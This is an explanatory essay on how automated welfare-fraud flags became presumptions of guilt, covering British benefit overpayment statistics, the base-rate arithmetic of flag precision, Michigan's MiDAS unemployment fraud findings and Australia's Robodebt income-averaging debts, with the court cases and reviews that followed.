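# Automation bias and the presumption of guilt in welfare-fraud algorithms

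## How a computer flag becomes an accusation of fraud

Governments pay benefits to people who are out of work, ill, disabled, retired or raising children. Most of those payments depend on facts that claimants report themselves, such as their earnings, their savings, who lives with them and which country they live in. Some reports are false and others go out of date. No agency has the staff to re-examine every claim, so agencies use computers to choose which ones to check. A flag is a computer output that marks a claim or a claimant for checking.

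A flag does an honest claimant little harm if a competent person checks and clears it before anything else happens, but often nobody did. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, traces similar failures in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia, where agencies accused people of fraud or sent them debt notices based on automated output. A great many of the accusations did not hold up when someone examined them.

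Part of the harm comes from automation bias, people's tendency to give a computer's output more weight than the evidence warrants and to look less hard for contrary information. In other cases, no person looked at the flag, managers had removed the check, or the rules left it to claimants to prove their innocence.

### Why agencies use these tools

In 2024-25 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to more than 23 million people, overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The department attributed £6.5 billion of that to fraud, £1.9 billion to mistakes by claimants and £1.0 billion to mistakes by officials. The department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) revises the 2024-25 total to £9.4 billion and estimates overpayments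 of £9.9 billion for 2025-26, with £6.8 billion attributed to fraud.

The department estimates these totals by reviewing a random sample of claims and scaling up. For the 2025-26 estimates it reviewed 13,043 claims, about one in 2,000 of those in payment on the benefits it measured (Department for Work and Pensions, *Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). So it knows roughly how much it overpays but, in most cases, not to whom. In 2024-25 it overpaid an estimated £6.35 billion on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and traced £1.35 billion in new overpayments to particular claimants. A tool that directs staff to the right claims closes some of that gap.

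Organised crime strengthens the case for using computers to detect fraud. Gilman, a severe critic of these systems, accepts that anti-fraud work is necessary and cites an official American estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, 11% to 15% of the total paid. Criminal groups did much of the stealing, using stolen identities and automated programs to file claims in several states at once. A caseworker who reads one application at a time is unlikely to notice that forty applicants share a bank account, but a computer can find this in seconds. Early detection can also help honest claimants, because the longer an agency overpays them, the more they end up owing.

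### Fraud, error and suspicion

Fraud is knowingly taking money one is not entitled to, while error is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. The British department's statisticians class an overpayment as fraud when three conditions are met: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand how that affected the claim, and acted, or is suspected of having acted, with fraudulent intent. If there is no sign of intent, they class the same overpayment as claimant error. If the fault lies wholly with the department, a local authority or the tax authority, they class it as official error.

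In its methodology note, the department describes its fraud estimates as "not a measure of proven fraud" and contrasts them with criminal investigations, which need evidence that could prove fraud in court beyond reasonable doubt. The £6.5 billion is therefore an estimate of money overpaid in cases where reviewers found evidence of dishonesty, suspected it, or in some circumstances assumed it.

Comparing two databases can show that two figures differ, but not whether anyone intended to deceive. The difference may come from a lie, a forgotten form, a clerk's typing mistake, a fault in the other database or a thief using the claimant's name. Gilman argues that most of what officials in the United States called welfare fraud before the pandemic was either honest error under complicated rules or theft by other people in the system, such as agency caseworkers. The National Audit Office likewise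 lists the complexity of the British system among the causes of genuine mistakes by both officials and claimants.

### From match to penalty

Suppose a woman loses her job in March, claims unemployment benefit and truthfully reports that she has no wages. Her former employer's payroll software keeps filing returns in her name until June.

Data matching means comparing benefit records with records from another source, such as tax or travel data, to find discrepancies. Here the agency's computer compares her claim with the payroll returns and finds wages in April where she reported none. A simple rule flags any difference above a set amount, including this one. Other agencies use a risk score, a number from a statistical model that ranks claimants by their estimated likelihood of fraud or error, and flag everyone above a cut-off. Gilman describes Michigan's system as a rudimentary set of rules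 and the Dutch one as partly predictive. A claimant can dispute a match because it concerns a particular fact, such as April's wages. A high score can be much harder to dispute, because it may mean only that her claim resembles earlier claims that investigators marked as suspect, which she cannot disprove with a document.

At this stage nobody has checked the payroll entry against an independent source, and some systems have no caseworker to do it. A caseworker who phones the employer or reads the leaving letter already in the claimant's file can clear the flag in a few minutes, but one who only confirms that the two figures differ is repeating what the computer has already established.

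Once a claimant is flagged, the agency can keep paying her while it asks questions, or it can stop paying first. Stopping first shifts the cost of any delay from the public to her. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped first when it matched child benefit claims with travel records. It suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

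The agency then demands evidence by a deadline. She has to show that she did *not* work in April, and the best witness is the employer that made the mistake. She also has to see the request in time. Gilman reports that Michigan's system posted questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using and gave them ten days to answer.

The agency should then decide separately whether it overpaid her and whether she meant to deceive it, but a badly designed system settles both questions at once. A finding of overpayment creates a debt, which the agency may recover from later benefits, wages or tax refunds. A finding of fraud adds a penalty, and sometimes a record that employers can find. In Michigan the total demand could reach four times the original benefit, plus interest. The agency may well reach both findings without anyone telephoning the employer about the April payroll entry.

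### How often a flag is wrong

Even a good tool can produce mostly false flags if the base rate, the share of checked claims that are wrong, is low.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 claims are wrong, which makes 2,000 wrong claims and 98,000 correct ones. Suppose also that the system flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It then flags 1,600 wrong claims and 4,900 correct ones. More of the flagged claims are correct because there are far more correct claims to begin with. The 4,900 flags on correct claims are false positives. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong (agencies often call it the hit rate), is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%.

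That is still far better than chance. If staff picked 6,500 of these claims at random, they would find about 130 wrong ones and needlessly check about 6,370 people whose claims were correct. The tool is therefore useful for deciding which claims to check, but an agency that treats its flags as proof will be wrong three times out of four.

Suppose the agency now compares every flag with an independent record before it acts against the claimant, and this check clears 80% of the flagged claims that are correct and, by mistake, 10% of those that are wrong. That leaves 980 false flags and 1,440 true ones, and precision rises to about 60%. The agency also misses 160 wrong claims that it had originally flagged. Even after this check, a flag is not proof, because two in five of the remaining flags fall on people whose claims are correct.

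The same calculation can be done in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a claim is wrong are 1 to 49. A wrong claim is 16 times as likely as a correct one to be flagged (80% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 49. A wrong claim is also 4.5 times as likely to remain flagged after the record check (90% against 20%), which raises the odds to 72 to 49, a probability of about 60%. This calculation of the check's effect is valid only if the second record goes wrong independently of the first.

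The check often shares the original record's errors. If the agency checks the woman's April wages against a government income database that takes its figures from the same payroll returns, the two will match and both will be wrong. Suppose half of the 4,900 false flags come from a fault that both records share. The check clears none of those 2,450 people and 80% of the other 2,450, and precision reaches only 33%. If all the false flags come from shared faults, the check clears nobody innocent and still lets the 160 wrong claims through, so the agency is slightly worse off than with no check.

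| Stage | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| After an independent record check | 1,440 | 980 | 60% |
| After a check, half the false flags from shared faults | 1,440 | 2,940 | 33% |
| After a check, all the false flags from shared faults | 1,440 | 4,900 | 23% |

Real base rates vary widely between benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that in 2025-26 it overpaid 2 in 100 State Pension claims, 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit), 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims and 33 in 100 claims for Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. The imaginary tool above, with a precision of 25% at the State Pension's base rate, would reach 81% on Universal Credit without any change, so an agency cannot assume that a tool's precision on one benefit will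 hold for another.

These base rates cover all overpayments, and fraud is rarer. The department estimates State Pension fraud at £0 million after rounding, compared with £170 million of claimant error and £60 million of official error. Even a perfect model for detecting overpaid State Pension claims would therefore find almost no fraud. On Pension Credit, more than half of overpaid claims were over by less than £10 a week.

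Hit rates in actual use are not very different from the one in the worked example. The National Audit Office reports that British staff reviewing existing Universal Credit claims under a programme called Targeted Case Review found 20% of them incorrect in 2024-25. In a random sample, 24% were incorrect, but the department says the two figures are hard to compare because the programme looks for larger errors, while the random sample includes any error above 10p. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that, in the child benefit exercise, HMRC confirmed as ineligible 54% of the matches it investigated in a pilot and 38% in the first rollout.

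### Three ways to presume guilt

Benefit agencies mostly act through administrative decisions, where the presumption of innocence is weaker than in criminal courts. An agency can end up with a presumption of guilt, treating a flagged claimant as a fraudster until the claimant proves otherwise. This can happen in three ways.

The most direct way a flag becomes an accusation is for the system to record it as a finding of fraud, with no step in between for checking the claim. Michigan's computer issued fraud determinations on its own between 2013 and 2015, and a court that considered the system described a process with no human involvement.

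An agency can also place the burden of proof on the claimant. The flag is still formally a query, but the agency will act on it unless the claimant disproves it. Gilman writes that Australians who received automated debt notices had to repay or show that they owed nothing, and that Dutch parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing. Even if a conscientious official is involved throughout, claimants with little evidence will lose, and people tend to throw away evidence such as old payslips.

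Finally, a flag can become an accusation when an agency treats silence as an admission. A claimant who does not answer in time loses, whatever the reason. Silence is some evidence of guilt, because guilty people have a motive to keep quiet, but people also fail to reply because they have moved, fallen ill or never seen the letter.

When a claimant in the review sample fails to supply requested evidence, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ends the claim "with fraud assumed" and looks at the case again after four months. Until recently, the department restored payments without further checks to Universal Credit claimants who came back, and the assumed fraud stayed in the figures. Staff now ask returning claimants for the outstanding evidence and remove the assumed fraud if they provide it. That change alone lowered the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024-25 by £130 million.

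The department has a more cautious rule for people who never engage with a review when it has no evidence of why. It assumes fraud only if there was already a suspicion, and no fraud if the person claims again at a similar rate within four months. It classes the remaining cases as inconclusive and leaves them out of the headline estimate. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that, of roughly £1.4 billion in such claims in 2025-26, it counted £120 million as fraud and £1.1 billion as inconclusive. The rules show that an agency can treat silence as inconclusive. They are used to produce statistics and convict nobody, though the claimants in the sample do lose their payments.

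### What automation bias covers

None of those three routes requires a caseworker who trusts computers too much. Automation bias concerns cases where a caseworker is involved. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied it in flight simulations. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make a commission error when they follow a computer's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer didn't detect it.

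A caseworker who upholds the flag on the woman's April wages, even though her leaving letter is in the file, makes a commission error. One who passes an application with an obviously forged payslip because no flag appeared makes an omission error. False accusations come mainly from commission errors. Researchers first described automation bias in older kinds of automation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, where its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, count public administration among the high-stakes fields where it matters.

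A caseworker can mishandle the leaving letter in two ways, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the caseworker never opens the file, though it is readily accessible. In the strong form, the caseworker reads the letter and sides with the computer anyway. The paper associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with an unwarranted transfer of trust to the machine.

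Their account also limits the term. Someone who follows a wrong output without access to contrary evidence is mistaken but not biased, and they would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. The workload exclusion is debatable, because they list workload among the factors that affect how strongly the bias shows, and a caseworker with two minutes for each case may well be both overloaded and too trusting. The limit on evidence seems right, and it matters in practice. Training caseworkers to doubt the computer will not help a claimant if they cannot open her file or if there are no caseworkers.

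### Four questions for every system

To tell these causes apart in a real case, one needs to know four things about it.

1. What data raised the flag? It may have been a record of something that happened, an inference from such a record, or a statistical resemblance to other people. It also matters whether any second source was truly independent.
2. Who checked the flag before the claimant was harmed? Harm begins when the money stops, so a review that takes place after a suspension comes too late to count here.
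3. What could that person see? A reviewer who has only the flag, or only the record that produced it, has no means of discovering that it is wrong.
4. What did the claimant have to prove, with which documents, by what date, and what happened if no answer came?

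## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud findings without human review

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The system could take a case from the first flag to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone at the agency reading the file. Gilman reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff as it adopted MiDAS, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Over the next 22 months, the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

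The fullest description of MiDAS comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit that five of those people brought in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In a December 2020 ruling, the judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed if-then rules that the agency wrote and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded.

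### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

A case usually began with a mismatch between an employer's report and the claimant's. The agency's own arithmetic caused some of these mismatches. Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants by the week, so the agency often spread a quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with annual income. Someone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no wages for the other eight would appear to have hidden income in those eight weeks. In a notice to Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, the agency listed her wages as exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The judge treated her case as evidence of averaging.

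MiDAS then issued a questionnaire, the only step that staff could not carry out themselves. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system recorded by default that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated on the same form that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS was not programmed to distinguish a lie from a mistake, so it could not apply the legal definition of fraud.

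The system usually recorded its findings at night and then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it thought she had acted intentionally. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for the money and, if she did not pay, sent the state and federal tax authorities a request for her refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

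State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment. The agency billed Cole for $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties, five times the disputed benefits in all. (Gilman's figure of four times for the whole demand matches the penalty alone.)

The evidence in *Cahoo* shows that the agency sent some emails telling people to check their online accounts, although Gilman writes that it sent none. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, got one ten months after her benefits had ended, and she admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming. Former claimants had little reason to open such messages, whether or not they had committed fraud.

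Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved. The agency kept writing to her old address, even as the post office returned its letters, and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk acknowledged that she should have updated her address and that she had reported her wages wrongly by mistake. A competent reviewer might well have found an overpayment, but the rules treated the error as fraud without anyone asking whether it was intentional.

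### Who wrote the presumption of guilt

Automation bias cannot explain the roughly 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS made without human review, because no caseworker was there to defer to it. The presumption of guilt was in the agency's own rules, and a clerk following the same logic tree on paper would have had to reach the same result.

Before MiDAS, staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant", according to CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that the state hired to help plan and manage the project. The firm advised the agency to reverse that culture and suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud.

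Some of CSG's advice would have helped claimants. It recommended that the form explain the evidence and the sums at stake, and that an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. The agency's new form instead left out the facts of the allegation, along with the old form's warning that failing to respond would count as fraud. CSG's proposed review was also lopsided, because an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, which would have encouraged busy staff to agree with it.

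People inside the agency objected. In its 2021 summary judgment ruling, the district court cited testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In 2015 staff told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and that August she had its automatic fraud decisions turned off. A month later the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations.

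The state also gained financially from false fraud findings until those findings were reversed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. This growth does not prove that money motivated the state.

### How many findings survived a second look

The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, comes from a first review in 2016 that covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency did the review itself after Congressman Sander Levin asked for an inquiry, though some later accounts, including Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), credit the state's Auditor General. The review covered cases that the computer had decided alone, not a random sample of all fraud findings,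 so the 93% rate does not necessarily apply to the rest.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing its fraud determinations in August 2017. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers every case in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
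| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, completed review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the completed review | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 75% of the computer-only cases it reviewed later, which is still a terrible record for findings that carried a fourfold penalty.

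The agency reports that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than the 93% suggests. Its rules wrongly treated an overpayment as proof of dishonesty.

Investigators may well have stopped some false findings, but the gap between 85% and 44% may also partly reflect which claimants the agency managed to reach. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that also included contact with the claimant. The people who never saw the questionnaire were probably concentrated in the computer-only group, where failing to respond was enough by itself for a finding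 of fraud.

Fully automated cases were also hard to separate from those involving staff. In Hyon Pak's case, a staff member typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the file, and about four hours later the system closed it with a finding of fraud. The agency's count of staff-involved cases fell from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August, even though the total under review had grown.

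The 44% is informative in another way, because it is so high. An interim report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among 14,454 staff-involved cases. In 72% of them, the original finding had rested on averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. So averaging alone accounts for the reversal of about a third of all the staff-involved cases reviewed by then. Staff who accepted averaged wages were following agency policy. (The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not, so some of the claimants may in fact have hidden wages.)

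In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. If automation bias played a part in Michigan, it most likely did so in these cases, because an investigator who trusted the flag less might have contacted the claimant the first time. But the agency had just lost a third of its staff, so investigators might also have lacked the time, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

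### Due process and the question of who pays

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process, which generally means notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Lawyers for people accused of fraud argued that Michigan had taken benefits, wages and tax refunds without notice or a chance to respond.

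Grant Bauserman's case shows that prompt replies did not always help. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. He sued for damages on behalf of everyone in the same position.

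The state argued that claimants had a remedy in the ordinary appeals process. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well. It found that appealing a benefits decision did not meet that standard, because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS itself. Two of the dissenters replied that only the legislature can create that right to damages. The court did not decide whether the state had violated due process, and no trial followed. Gilman reports that the case ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement, on top of the $20.8 million in refunds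 that the agency had announced in 2017.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* sued individual officials and the contractors. FAST said it had only built what the state ordered, and CSG said it had no power to set policy. In 2020 the district court let the claims against both continue. The judge wrote that following orders was no defence for FAST when there were many reasons to question them. The claims against CSG were harder to decide, since giving bad advice may not be enough for liability, but CSG had also managed the project on site.

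The contractors also argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge answered that the plaintiffs would have a complaint even if employees had taken part at every step, because the injury was losing property without adequate notice or a chance to respond. That seems right to me in principle, and it matters well beyond Michigan. If an official must apply the same rule as the software when a claimant doesn't respond, the official's approval gives the claimant no added protection.

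In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let the due process claim against the officials proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had ended benefits and seized property without a prior hearing. The use of a computer did not change their right to that hearing. By 2023, when the court decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the evidence had narrowed the case. The four remaining plaintiffs had stopped claiming benefits before the agency accused them, and it had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before taking any money. Officials are immune from damages unless they violate a clearly established right, and the court found no earlier case that clearly covered these facts. It dismissed the claims against the last two supervisors without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

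The two contractors settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000, according to Gilman. Together, they paid less than 1% of the *Bauserman* settlement amount, though their money went to a few individuals rather than a class. The state therefore paid nearly all the cost, and no court made a final ruling on how responsible a company is for coding an agency's unfair rule.

### What Michigan uses now

Staff have made the agency's fraud determinations since August 2015. A later law bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification, the Associated Press (2017) reports. In a separate federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings.

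MiDAS stayed in service for another decade. In its response to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said the system was programmed to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. Gilman notes that claimants were still in court in 2025, alleging that the agency was improperly freezing benefits.

In 2023 the agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The new system, MiUI, went live on 9 November 2026. State officials say it automates standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

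## Australia's Robodebt: debts calculated from averaged income

Michigan's agency spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Australia's Department of Human Services did the same with up to a year of wages, then billed hundreds of thousands of people for benefits they would not have been entitled to if their earnings had really been that even.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink offices, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 under a series of official names, but Australians called it Robodebt. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. In May 2015 the government adopted a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from people who had misreported their wages. The department started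 with 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years to June 2013.

### From an annual wage to a fortnightly debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is entitled to help, even if they earned well in earlier months. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid each worker over a period, and employers did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year.

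The department's computer compared the tax office's total with the income the claimant had reported. If the two differed, the department wrote to the claimant and asked for an online explanation. If the claimant did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as though the claimant had earned the average, and any benefit paid above the recalculated amount became a debt.

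This example uses a simplified version of the Australian benefit rule, in which benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. A man earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and claims nothing. He then loses his job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
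| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| False debt per fortnight | none, as he was not claiming | A$425 |

The A$425 is half of the A$850 by which his averaged income exceeds the threshold. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525 that he does not owe.

Suppose another claimant hid her wages of A$2,000 a fortnight while claiming a full benefit of A$600, and stopped claiming when the job ended. She was entitled to nothing in those 13 fortnights, so she owes A$7,800. Averaging also gives her a debt of A$5,525. The annual total is the same for both claimants, so it can't show which one was honest.

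If the man's employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$2,000 in the working fortnights and nothing in the rest, and the false debt would have disappeared. Exact dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next, as casual workers' hours often do. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government already held data that contradicted the assumption of a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed some of this data for the inquiry, had warned about averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

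### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the claimant to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, and often after the claimant had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

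Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as sufficient grounds for a debt unless the claimant disproved it. Staff no longer had to read the file or ask the employer first. The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Managers told compliance officers to direct people to the website.

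The department also stopped selecting the most suspicious cases. It went back over years in which staff had already reviewed the biggest discrepancies, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money. The remaining matches were likely to include fewer and smaller real debts, so they needed more checking than the earlier cases, but the department checked them less.

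The department changed the rule before it automated the work. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but relied on the tax figure when a claimant did not respond. It gave the online system a limited release in July 2016 and a full release that September. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. The department had not properly evaluated the 2015 trials, although the pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

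Some of the faults were ordinary software errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better testing would have caught these errors, but without them the system would still have calculated debts from averaged income.

### Payslips from five years ago

To avoid having their income averaged, claimants had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, in some cases about five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Some claimants did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department had legal powers to get the same records from employers, but it left claimants to get them without those powers.

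Normally, whoever claims a debt exists has to prove it. Carney lists the reversal of that burden among the scheme's legal faults, along with using averages instead of actual income and failing to apply the correct standard of proof.

The department's letters told people "You need to tell us", although it had not issued them under any law that allowed it to demand information. It sent them to the last address or online account it had on file. Many of these people had left benefits years before and had since moved house or stopped checking the account. When they didn't reply, the department went straight to averaging their income.

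Answering the letter was also risky. It told people to go online and confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. Many did so because the total was right, and nobody had warned them that the department would then spread it across fortnights when they had not worked. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, another web page ended with text under which anyone who clicked "Next" admitted the overpayment and agreed to a repayment plan. Many people clicked without reading that far.

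The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department deducted the debt from current claimants' payments, and it could take former claimants' tax refunds and send debt collectors after them. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017.

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". In the worked example, this would raise the man's bill to A$6,077.50. The law allowed the penalty only if a claimant had failed to report a change in income, and department lawyers seem to have assumed that any debt calculated by averaging proved that they had. Michigan's MiDAS also inferred wrongdoing from overpayments and imposed a far larger penalty, but in Australia the overpayment often did not exist. Most Robodebt demands were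 formally debts, not findings of fraud. But Moynihan reports that the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, said on television that people would have to repay and "may end up in prison". According to evidence before the Royal Commission, fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

### What officials had been told

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, its lawyers advised in writing that averaging might be inconsistent with the law because benefits depended on actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation.

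Within two weeks, the draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015.

Moynihan writes that compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, in person and in writing, and that their managers dismissed the complaints. That December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about the inaccurate averages and the difficulty of finding old pay records. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of wrong debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it.

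The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, began an inquiry. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who said the government could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case to support this. The department sent the Ombudsman the new advice without the earlier advice. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials sent it but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax figures. People had always been able to correct them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

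Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could decide benefit disputes afresh, set debts aside because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned. Human Services did not appeal against these rulings. It corrected the individual cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made it easier for the department to continue the practice.

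In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

### *Amato* and the repayments

Two court cases in 2019 ended the scheme. In *Masterton*, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish the debt because the claimant's income had varied. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, much as it had dealt with the tribunal's rulings case by case. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. He replied in September that an average could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported.

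The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged tax information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total repaid or written off at A$1.751 billion.

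Counts of the people affected vary. Carney gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people and calls them all legally unfounded and false. Jenkins (2021) reports in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* that Justice Bernard Murphy, in the 2021 class-action judgment, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Carney's higher count probably also includes debts calculated from better evidence, since Services Australia, as Human Services is now called, states that it used averaging for some debts under the programme. None of these figures shows how many people owed nothing, because Australia cancelled the averaged debts as a class, including those of people who had been overpaid. Michigan re-examined its cases one by one and could therefore publish a reversal rate.

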